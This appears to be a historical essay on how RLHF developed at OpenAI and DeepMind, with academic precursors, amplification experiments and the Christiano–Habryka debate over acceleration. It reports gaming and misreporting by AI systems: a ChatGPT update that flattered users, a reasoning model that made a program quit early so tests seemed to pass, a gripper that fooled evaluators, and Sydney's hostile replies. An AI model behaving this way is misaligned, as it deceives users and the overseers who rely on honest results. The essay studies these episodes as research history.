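While OpenAI moved to language, DeepMind's researchers concentrated on agents. In 2019 Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his team had "a special focus on agents", whereas discussion at OpenAI centred on answering questions and fine-tuning language models. His team was training agents to follow written instructions in simulated 3D worlds, and reward modelling had worked on every problem they had tried. Leike's account is good evidence of the difference because he gave it before anyone knew which choice would lead to a product. Agents in simulated worlds had no obvious customers, while OpenAI was about to start selling access to GPT-3.

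DeepMind's attitude to large models may have contributed. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that the laboratory underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. It quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering. The same passage describes what Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, loved about his own laboratory, so it may reflect rivalry. But it fits the order of events, since human feedback became valuable in a product only once there was a capable language model to apply it to.

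By September 2022 DeepMind had such a model, Sparrow, and caution becomes a better explanation. Irving called it a proof of concept that was not ready for release, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. Glaese and colleagues had also written that the rules needed substantial work before real-world use. In Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), Hassabis argued that developers should study systems scientifically before releasing them, though by then he was planning to release Sparrow more widely that year. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes him as saying that, given the choice, he would have "left it in the lab for longer".

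Hassabis made these comments after ChatGPT's success, when caution was also a flattering explanation for DeepMind being late. Irving's explanation is more convincing because it came first, and Sparrow's failures were real. But OpenAI released InstructGPT even though it also had serious faults. InstructGPT was replacing GPT-3, which OpenAI's customers already used and liked less, so it was an improvement despite its flaws. DeepMind would have been launching something new, overseen by a parent company with far more to lose.

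Google's business may be another reason. The Decoder described the company as facing an "innovator's dilemma", in which a successful firm hesitates to sell something that could damage its main product. A chatbot that answers questions competes with a search engine, and Google had not turned its earlier chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, into products either. This outsider's interpretation could explain why Google held back a finished chatbot, but not why DeepMind's reward-modelling team was still working mainly on agents in 2019.

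The choice of research subject therefore explains most of the delay before 2021, and caution and commercial interests probably explain more of what happened afterwards. Staff moves support this. Leike spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and recursive reward modelling (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*), and within about a year of joining OpenAI he was announcing a product. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and produced a research prototype. Both were experts in the method at each laboratory, so DeepMind probably did not lack expertise.

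### Several sources of reward

By 2025 both laboratories were using human preferences as one source of reward among several. OpenAI described its approach that May, after withdrawing a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter users. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on good answers written by people or by other models. Reinforcement learning then combines signals about whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like them. The withdrawn update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Christiano had warned in 2014 that people judging a system could approve of its behavior by mistake, as ChatGPT's users did here.

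Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a mixture somewhat like Sparrow's. One reward model learns from human preference data, and a "critic", a language model given written instructions, grades answers against set criteria. In Sparrow, people judged whether a reply broke a rule, and a model learned to predict their judgments. The critic doesn't need a new set of human labels for each written standard, so the standards are much easier to change.

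OpenAI has gone further in this direction for safety. In deliberative alignment, a method it published in December 2024, a model learns the text of OpenAI's safety policies and reasons about them before answering. Another model is given the relevant policy and grades the answers. This part of the training needs no answers written or labelled by people. People supply their judgement by writing the policy, so a few writers do work that InstructGPT's labellers did one answer at a time.

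For mathematics and programming, both laboratories increasingly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. This avoids the cost of labelling and the errors of a learned reward, but a model can still exploit a badly designed check. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to make a program quit early so that the tests appeared to succeed, much as the gripper in 2017 had learned to fool human evaluators.

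Checks of this kind help little with tone, advice or creative writing, where there is often no correct answer to compare with, and learned human preferences are hardest to replace there. The 2025 accounts show that both laboratories routinely used the method, but not how much weight human preferences carried against the other signals or how much of a model's behaviour they determined. Both laboratories have released newer models since then, and the mixture of signals may have changed.

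## Comparison cases: the method without a laboratory, and the laboratory with another method

At OpenAI and DeepMind, RLHF was a promising method with strong backing, so its history there cannot by itself show how much the laboratories mattered. Three other cases partly separate the method from the backing. Academics had tried much the same method before 2017 without a large AI laboratory. OpenAI also backed a different method, amplification, which was Christiano's proposal for using AI to help the overseer. A non-profit called Ought worked on amplification too, but with grants instead of a laboratory.

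| Case | Same as for RLHF at OpenAI | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Academic systems, 2009–2016 | The basic method of learning what people prefer and training a policy on the prediction | Employers, funders, scale and the learning algorithms available |
| Amplification at OpenAI, 2018–2021 | Christiano, his employer and many colleagues, and at first the Open Philanthropy grant | The method |
| Ought, 2018–2023 | Christiano's ideas and support, and Open Philanthropy's money | The method, and no large models of its own |

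### TAMER and APRIL

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. A person watches an agent and reacts to what it does, and the software learns to predict those reactions. In the version that the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes, each reaction counts as −1, 0 or +1, and the agent follows a simple rule:

chosen action = the action a that maximises Ĥ(s, a)

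Here s is the agent's situation and Ĥ is the predicted reaction. This is almost the same rule that Christiano gave Arthur five years later. The 2017 algorithm differs more from Christiano's rule than this one does.

*Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) explains that people react a moment late, so TAMER also has to match each reaction to the recent action that prompted it. The bigger limitation is that a person has to watch the agent as it learns. Christiano and colleagues point out that researchers had applied TAMER only where an agent could learn the desired behaviour orders of magnitude faster than in the tasks Christiano's team studied. A single Atari run in the team's work included 900 hours of play, more than anyone could have watched.

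The system most like the 2017 algorithm is the one that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described in *APRIL* (2012). They worked near Paris and were interested in swarms of robots. What matters in a swarm is how the whole group behaves, so an expert can hardly write a reward for one robot or demonstrate what it should do. The expert can still say which of two attempts was better. APRIL repeats three steps:

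1. The agent makes a complete attempt at the task.
2. The expert says whether it was better than the best attempt so far.
3. The software updates its model of the expert's preferences and uses it to choose the next policy to show.

The preference model is very simple. The software sorts the agent's sensor and motor readings into D kinds of situation, and describes an attempt by the share of time the agent spent in each:

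predicted value = w₁ × share₁ + w₂ × share₂ + … + w_D × share_D

The expert's rankings determine the weights. If the expert keeps ranking attempts that spend more time high on a hill above the others, the weight for that situation rises. Such a model needs very little data, but it cannot represent a preference that depends on the order of events.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated problems. In one, a car had to reach the top of a mountain. In the other, the policy chose drug doses over a 12-month cancer treatment, and had to keep the tumour small and the drug's toxicity low. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 parameters. On both problems, about 15 rankings were enough to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. The 2017 team collected more than 350 times as many comparisons for each Atari game.

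These tests used a formula instead of an expert to do the ranking, so that the results would be reproducible. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's 2012 system also never had real human feedback, and it relied on stronger assumptions. They assumed that the reward measured how close the agent came to an unknown ideal policy of a simple mathematical form, and that the software could start the agent from any state. Christiano and colleagues could not make the second assumption, because a randomly chosen state in a complex simulation is usually one that the agent could never reach.

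### Money, deep networks or interest

Lack of money does not explain why these systems stayed small. The European Union paid for Akrour's position through a robotics project, and a French national agency paid for part of the research. A project of that kind could have paid for many Atari runs, which cost about $61 each in 2017.

Academics also studied the subject. Christiano and colleagues list ten papers on learning from human ratings or rankings published between 2011 and 2016, including one by Wirth and Fürnkranz in 2013. But Akrour's group mainly wanted to learn from as few rankings as possible, and small standard problems suit that aim, though the group also planned to try APRIL on large robotic problems. They suspected that experts often like or dislike only a fragment of an attempt, which is close to the reason for showing people short clips. Other researchers took the work in different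 directions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, builds on TAMER to study whether an agent can learn from its trainer's facial expressions.

The best explanation for the small scale in 2012 is the absence of deep networks. A weighted sum over a list of situations cannot interpret a game screen, and reinforcement learning that could was only just emerging. Several groups then used it to scale up related methods. Christiano and colleagues cite work from 2016 that did this for imitating demonstrations and for inferring a person's goal from them. In 2018 Warnell and others published Deep TAMER, which uses a deep network to predict the trainer's reactions. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, the Deep TAMER agent ended up playing better than its human trainers.

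Deep TAMER suggests that the older academic work could be scaled up once the tools existed, but it came out after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, so it is weak evidence that academics would have done this without that paper's example. DeepMind published its first deep-learning results on Atari in 2013, so for about four years somebody could have combined such a system with human comparisons. Missing tools therefore explain less of the delay the closer we get to 2017. OpenAI had Christiano, who wanted human feedback to work with the most capable systems available because he expected to need it for safety. A researcher who wanted to save an expert's time had less reason to take on the engineering.

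### Amplification on five puzzles

Christiano also advocated amplification at OpenAI. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested it on five mathematical puzzles. A short program replaced the human overseer. It could split each kind of question into easier ones and look up simple facts.

One puzzle concerns a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items. The system has to say where an item ends up after as many as 63 repetitions. To answer for 13 repetitions, the program does the following:

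1. It asks the system where the item is after six.
2. It asks where an item in that position would be after six more.
3. It looks up the effect of one further shuffle.

At first the system answers at random, so the program can handle only two or three repetitions, using only its own look-ups. The system learns to copy those answers. The program can then use them to work out four to seven repetitions, and the system learns those answers too. By the end, the system answers without splitting the question, and it may use a quite different method.

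The researchers compared this with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, although it took about twice as much computing per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples, whereas the researchers consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, because they trained another model to imitate how the program split questions and used that model in its place most of the time. The reward model had made human feedback practical in 2017 in much the same way.

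The result shows that a system can learn from a team that includes copies of itself, even though the copies know nothing at the start. It provides very little evidence about human overseers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that using a program with a perfect recipe for breaking up questions cannot show whether people can break up interesting real ones, or whether a model could learn the messier ways they would do it. They argue that people can by analogy with organisations, which often outperform individuals, and add that copies of an AI system would be easier to coordinate than employees because the copies have no conflicting interests.

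### Summaries of whole books

The next test used real labellers and language models. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so software cut each book into about 200 passages and the model summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and kept combining the results until one summary was left, usually after three rounds.

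Labellers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at every level. The researchers then trained the model with a reward model, as they had in their earlier work on Reddit posts. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, but only 10 to 15 minutes to write one example or make a set of three comparisons. In the time they spent on 100,000 examples and comparisons, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

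For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to more than 15%. Some human summaries received the same scores. The model's summaries were much worse than people's on average, and they often read like a list of events.

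Some of the mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. An early summary may also drop a clue that seems trivial until the last chapter of a mystery. Labellers could not correct such errors at later stages, when the model summarized earlier summaries, because Wu and colleagues had told them to judge each summary only against the text the model had received.

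Training on the upper levels was also disappointing. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the largest model became noticeably worse with further training on all levels. The researchers had several theories but no good explanation, and could not rule out a bug. They found that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. An overseer who relies on AI help therefore gives poorer feedback when the help is poor, which is one way amplification can fail.

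The project also included a test missing from the Reddit and InstructGPT studies. On short passages, with a 6-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues compared spending all the labelling time on examples with dividing it between examples and comparisons. With a small amount of data, the two approaches were about equal. With more, a model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 examples. At their estimates of 6.5 minutes per example and 1.8 minutes per comparison, it also took less labelling:

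examples and comparisons: 10,000 × 6.5 + 10,000 × 1.8 = 83,000 minutes, or about 1,380 hours

examples only: 20,000 × 6.5 = 130,000 minutes, or about 2,170 hours

This is better evidence for learning a reward than either of the other studies provides, though only for summarising passages from books.

### Why OpenAI's backing was not enough

The book project and InstructGPT make an unusually close comparison. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang led the book project and are the first two names on the InstructGPT paper. The projects overlapped in time, and both fine-tuned GPT-3 with reward models and paid labellers. InstructGPT became a product within months, but neither the book method nor the puzzle method became a normal stage of training. The most similar technique in the 2025 accounts of how OpenAI and Google DeepMind train their main models is using one language model to grade another, which does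 not involve a person dividing up a task.

OpenAI had supported work on amplification. Christiano and Amodei published the puzzle results in 2018, and the book paper appeared about three years later, after Christiano had left. If a laboratory's money, engineers and patience were enough for a method to catch on, amplification should have had a good chance.

The difference seems to lie in what each method offered at the time. InstructGPT fixed a problem that customers ran into every day, on tasks that a labeller could judge without help. Amplification is for tasks that people cannot judge without help, and GPT-3 was not yet good at many of those. Book summaries were a rare example, and even they needed amplification partly because GPT-3 could not read an entire book at once, as later models can. Wu and colleagues also left out distillation, because it would have required a model that could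 take in much more text.

### Ought's experiments with people

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought to find ways for machine learning to help people think. Its early experiments on amplification examined whether people can solve a problem in pieces when nobody sees the whole, a question OpenAI had avoided in its puzzle experiments. Ought called this way of solving problems factored cognition.

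Ought had far more grant money than Christiano had received for his essays:

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 |
| By December 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $225,000 over two years |
| By December 2018 | Long-Term Future Fund | $10,000 |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 |

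The last figure is from Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, but Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* gives $1,333,333. Either way, the total is more than 60 times Christiano's $50,000. He also made a grant to Ought himself. In *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy lists his enthusiasm for the plan and its own trust in his judgement among the reasons for the first award.

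Ought (2018) described two early sets of experiments. In one, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person usually had 90 seconds to work on a piece of the problem. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted in their one-hour sessions. In the other, people worked on programming puzzles in relay, each spending ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they solved four of 40 puzzles. Some of them could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so it is hard to say how many failures the relay caused.

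Stuhlmüller was reluctant to draw conclusions from this, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought was still learning how to run such experiments.

A more careful test followed, in which people evaluated arguments instead of producing answers. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explained on LessWrong that they used human participants and no machine learning because they wanted to learn whether amplification and similar proposals were viable. Ought (2020) reported the design and results:

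1. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false.
2. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined them.
3. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold.
4. The researchers counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

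The experiment covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. At the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and other reasonable choices gave 55% or 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of only a few steps.

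The errors resemble those in the book summaries. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. It sounded convincing because the characters were called "kids" and "brats" in the supporting quotations. Other parts of the review made clear that they were adults, but no short quotation could show this.

Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and analyse scientific papers. The change was partly planned, since Open Philanthropy had noted in 2018 that Ought expected to move towards applications. Ought also kept some of the idea. Its *Factored Cognition* contrasts systems made of steps that people can understand and supervise with systems trained only on their final results. The latter description fits InstructGPT. Ought (2023) announced in September that it had sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and that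 most of its staff had moved there. The company had raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

Grants funded several years of work on amplification at Ought, including experiments that OpenAI had not done, but this work did not turn amplification into a method that AI developers used. Ought eventually had a successful product, but it was a tool for researchers, not a way of training models.

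### Limits of the comparison

Three cases are very few, and anyone choosing them now already knows which method succeeded. A list made in 2016 might have included ideas that are now forgotten, some with generous backing and some with none.

Amplification is also harder than RLHF. It needs everything that RLHF needs, plus a way to divide each task and helpers whose errors do not build up. This difficulty alone may explain why it stalled at both OpenAI and Ought, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about the value of either kind of support. The academic case has a similar problem, because Akrour's group lacked both a laboratory and modern deep learning.

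The cases are also not independent of each other. OpenAI staff took part in Ought's sessions, and Christiano sat on the board that approved the sale to Elicit. William Saunders worked on Ought's film-review experiment, and the book project's researchers thanked him for his thinking about their research agenda.

These weaknesses matter less for the conclusion that support does not guarantee adoption than for the conclusion that RLHF needed a laboratory. Amplification at OpenAI is enough to establish the first, because it was well supported and still failed to spread. Establishing the second would require a project outside a laboratory that had deep networks, real human judges and a serious intention to scale up, and still failed. None of the academic projects before 2017 meets that description.

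## The dispute over whether it would have happened anyway

The comparison cases don't show what would have happened to RLHF without Christiano and OpenAI. Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about that question in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people in AI safety thought RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable.

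### A few days or $10 billion

Christiano replied that RLHF made little difference to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning on good answers) worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as AI improved, but thought companies would by then have such good reasons to build it that somebody certainly would. He also thought that safety researchers usually account for a small share of progress in AI, because there are few of them and they are not trying to speed it up.

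Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote, because readers had understood it in very different ways. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree with each other:

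0.3% × 4 years × 365 days ≈ 4.4 days

This estimate is for AI as a whole and doesn't measure how much earlier RLHF itself arrived. A researcher could bring a method forward by two years but powerful AI by only a few days, if the method contributes only a little to making AI powerful.

Habryka was baffled that anyone could think RLHF unimportant so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so most of the success was due to it. ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, beyond what GPT-3 had already attracted.

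Habryka also denied that others would inevitably have built RLHF. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he did not count. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his case. But DeepMind had published its work on Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. His claim holds only if DeepMind is excluded too, because Irving had come from OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had worked on the 2017 paper. Excluding laboratories with such ties is a fair way to test whether others would have built RLHF independently, but it leaves hardly any that could have provided a counterexample.

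Habryka also complained about how safety researchers had responded to his warnings. For two years he had been telling them that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. By his account, they replied that if it were much of an obstacle, people who wanted to sell AI would already be working on it. They also defended their work by saying that nobody else was likely to do it. He recalled hearing the first argument from Christiano, but said he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to come sooner or later, and that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem.

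### The chat window and Schulman's team

Christiano explained ChatGPT's success differently. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to its users, whereas earlier models were meant for software developers, and had made it very easy to try. Another commenter pointed out that it was also free. Most people had not realised how good GPT-3 was, or how much language models had improved since, so ChatGPT astonished them. Christiano thought a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

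He also expected the public to catch up soon even without ChatGPT, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That release came in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT's. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the surge of interest forward by 15 weeks at most. But OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4, so its release is not good evidence of what would have happened without RLHF.

Christiano named John Schulman as someone who would have built RLHF without him, because he believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman had turned to language models because GPT-3 did so well, and his research tastes were similar to Christiano's. When Habryka objected that concern about safety might have held Schulman back, Christiano replied that Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gives Habryka's objection some support, but as a specialist in reinforcement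 learning he did not need Christiano's essays to see what the method might do for a language model.

### How large an effect ChatGPT had

Christiano asked how Habryka had arrived at $10 billion. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well particular products did:

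$200–500 billion × 50% × 50% = $50–125 billion

ChatGPT would then have to account for between 8% and 20% of the part that depended on products. Habryka thought this was about right for the most successful AI product in years.

Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, and each employee cost $900,000 a year including equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter considered $50 billion for all the major companies together more likely.

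Christiano's objection was that the effects would not add up. Anyone who credits ChatGPT with $10 billion should presumably also credit the existence of OpenAI, several decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer, and the total soon exceeds all the variation there is. He later supplied an argument against his own objection. When causes are independent, it is the squares of their effects that add up:

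100 causes × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

If investment typically swings by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion.

Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, he said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of the total, but they still disagreed about the consequences.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
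|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | About $10 billion, on Habryka's broad definition | About $10 billion |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because OpenAI released ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Closer to 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small, since imitation would have done nearly as well | At least half |

Habryka's figure in weeks is higher mainly because he thought a good part of this money would go directly towards very powerful AI, and that it would speed up development three to five times as much as other AI investment. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Together, his estimates imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

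Neither based these numbers on records of what companies had spent. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. The UBS figure was reasonable evidence of ChatGPT's popularity, but it did not show how much of that popularity was due to RLHF. To know that, we would need to know how good a ChatGPT trained by imitation would have been.

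### Imitation against learned rewards

OpenAI had sold customers both text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which learned from a reward model. Christiano thought the difference was modest, based on direct comparisons he had seen. One commenter in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small-scale Turing tests, which check whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. That commenter thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was only about as good as text-davinci-003, and more annoying to use.

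These impressions are hard to weigh. OpenAI warned that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, so text-davinci-003 may have had advantages unrelated to RLHF. It also came out only a few days before ChatGPT. If developers had used it for six months without it attracting much attention, that would be strong evidence that the chat window mattered more than the training.

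OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT are less favourable to imitation. The preference formula from 2017 can turn labellers' preferences for the finished model, 85% over GPT-3 and 73% over the model that had only imitated examples, into leads on a single scale:

finished model's lead over GPT-3 = ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

finished model's lead over the imitating model = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99

imitating model's implied lead over GPT-3 = 1.73 − 0.99 = 0.74

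On this rough calculation, slightly more than half of the improvement came after the imitation stage. That is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well", although the later stages also had more human data to learn from. OpenAI's researchers compared the two ways of using labelling time on passages from books, and a mixture of examples and comparisons also beat examples alone.

However, the imitating model in the InstructGPT tests had copied only answers written by people. The method behind text-davinci-002 is stronger, because a model that also copies the best-rated answers of earlier models can learn things that no labeller thought to write. Some commenters counted this as a form of reinforcement learning, since repeating it pushes a model towards whatever people rate highly. Christiano's substitute for RLHF is therefore closely related to it. Both train a system on people's judgements of what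 AI systems have done, which was the main proposal in his essays.

In February 2023 Habryka thought he had found a better test. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, had become notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, by imitation of chat transcripts. If so, Habryka argued, using RLHF instead of imitation was what made a chatbot fit to sell. Nobody in the discussion confirmed Gwern's guess. One commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself a lot and text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, also trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka thought poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more imitation alone, it would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

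In the discussion of Sydney, one commenter guessed that imitation and RLHF differ modestly in how well they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones, and that companies care a lot about bad answers when deciding what to release. If so, tests of which answer people usually prefer would understate RLHF's commercial value. DeepMind's results for Sparrow fit this fairly well, since reinforcement learning added little to the quality of its evidence but helped when resistance to attack was also considered.

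Developers have since relied much more on rewards. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that they now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. They would have little reason to do this if imitation worked as well for agents. This only partly fits his prediction that RLHF would become more important, because in mathematics and programming the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer rather than from human feedback. It is also weak evidence of how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made by imitation in 2022.

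### Whether somebody else would have built it

Habryka and Christiano argued about whether someone would eventually have built RLHF, whether safety researchers made it arrive sooner, and whether that was good. They disagreed least about the first question. Habryka claimed that RLHF had not been certain to arrive when it did, which is compatible with its arriving later.

Christiano said much the same in an October 2023 podcast, Patel (2023), *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Asked how he had picked a theoretical problem that turned out to matter in practice, he said it was a little unfair to treat RLHF as a successful prediction, because he had thought it would happen at some point anyway. He called his contribution "mostly a case of acceleration". He thought his then-current research, by contrast, was unusual enough that it might never happen even if it was a good idea.

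Christiano is very probably right that RLHF would have come eventually. Academics had the basic method by 2012, and the 2017 version was cheap to run. Labs later wanted reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, so they would have built most of the software RLHF needs even if nobody had yet tried human feedback on language models. He thought that RLHF could have failed to catch on only if cruder alternatives had worked just as well, and that people would have tried it even then.

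It is harder to say how much earlier the work came. Florian Böhm's and Natasha Jaques's groups were close by 2019, but their results came after the 2017 paper, so they don't show what would have happened without it. Christiano himself said that his team had done the work before it was commercially important, and that someone would have done it later, "when it mattered".

For language models, that time probably came in 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 and its customers wanted answers instead of continuations. OpenAI first responded with imitation alone, in the trial version of January 2021. By then Irving's and Christiano's teams had spent about three years building software and learning how to manage labellers and how reward models fail. A laboratory starting from nothing in 2021 might have gone faster, with better models and more published research, but it would still have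 had to do much of the same work. A delay of one to three years therefore seems plausible for RLHF on language models. This is a judgement based on a few dates, and the delay could have fallen outside that range if imitation had satisfied customers for longer or if Schulman had started straight away.

Even a three-year delay in RLHF would have delayed powerful AI by much less than three years. Companies would have kept enlarging their models and made them usable by training them to imitate human examples. This is why Christiano could claim both that the research was worth doing early and that it brought powerful AI only a few days closer.

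Another critic argued that if others would have built RLHF anyway, the work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make something happen sooner or in a different way. In his case, the different way was a method whose reward developers can change, which he preferred to a collection of cruder fixes. He also thought the harm had to be weighed against the benefits, not just shown to exist.

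### Whether earlier was better

Christiano's main argument for starting early was that researchers cannot do much about hard problems until they have solved the basic ones. Before anyone had built RLHF, warnings about how it might fail were about a hypothetical system, and few people outside AI safety found them convincing. Afterwards, researchers could produce and measure the failures, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it optimized policies too strongly against a reward model and the summaries got worse. More ambitious proposals, including debate and recursive reward modelling, also need a way to learn rewards from an expensive overseer.

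Christiano thought that holding RLHF back would gain little time. If AI systems seemed less useful than they could be, people would underestimate them and spend less, then catch up quickly once they realised this. He would rather see training runs for very powerful AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because heavy spending would leave less room for a sudden increase. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he estimated that if AI were slowed by a year at that point, faster progress later would cancel half to two-thirds of the delay, leaving a gain of only four to six months.

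Habryka worried about who would join the race and how fast it would go. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the leaders of the existing AI laboratories, and thought regulation would be harder with both companies competing to build powerful AI. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford, and that sudden advances might also alarm the public into supporting regulation.

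Some of the better arguments for Habryka's side came from Christiano. He told Patel that if alignment research were the only thing making AI safer, doing it could never do more harm than good, even if it sped up AI. But governments also need time to write policies and build institutions, and any research that makes AI more useful leaves them less. Reliable AI is also more useful to dictators, who now depend on many people to carry out their orders. Christiano still thought that keeping AI unreliable would sacrifice more than most other ways of guarding against these risks, and that limiting computing power or capabilities would be much better.

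Christiano had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to debate and to breaking tasks into parts. He had expected these methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he later acknowledged that he had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even with GPT-3. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since researchers could have waited for companies to build RLHF and spent the intervening years on methods that suited smaller models. Others in AI safety have similarly argued for leaving RLHF to companies, which need it for their products, while safety researchers study the problems it does not solve.

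Some critics also thought RLHF would hide problems by teaching models to avoid anything that looks bad, so that developers would neglect deeper faults. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak overseer whose mistakes a stronger one can catch. He also doubted that developers without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, because they had many other superficial fixes to try first.

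If the rough dates above are right, researchers gained a year or more of experience with learned rewards, and the time lost was between a few days and a couple of months. On Christiano's figures, the gain outweighed the loss, provided the experience was useful. On Habryka's, this is much less clear, especially since Christiano's own account suggests that much of the hoped-for research could not begin until models were larger. The evidence on imitation supports Habryka somewhat more than Christiano allowed in his original post, but it does not show how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from its training.

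### Christiano's later statements

Christiano has been tentative about the effects of ChatGPT's publicity. In the footnote to his post, he called an earlier public awakening "plausibly positive". In the 2023 interview, he guessed that the publicity had done more harm than good, though he said this was not very clear and that the publicity was much less harmful than simply speeding up AI would have been. He was glad that governments had begun discussing AI policy, and thought a pause would be worth more in 2023 than two years earlier because people were better prepared to use the time.

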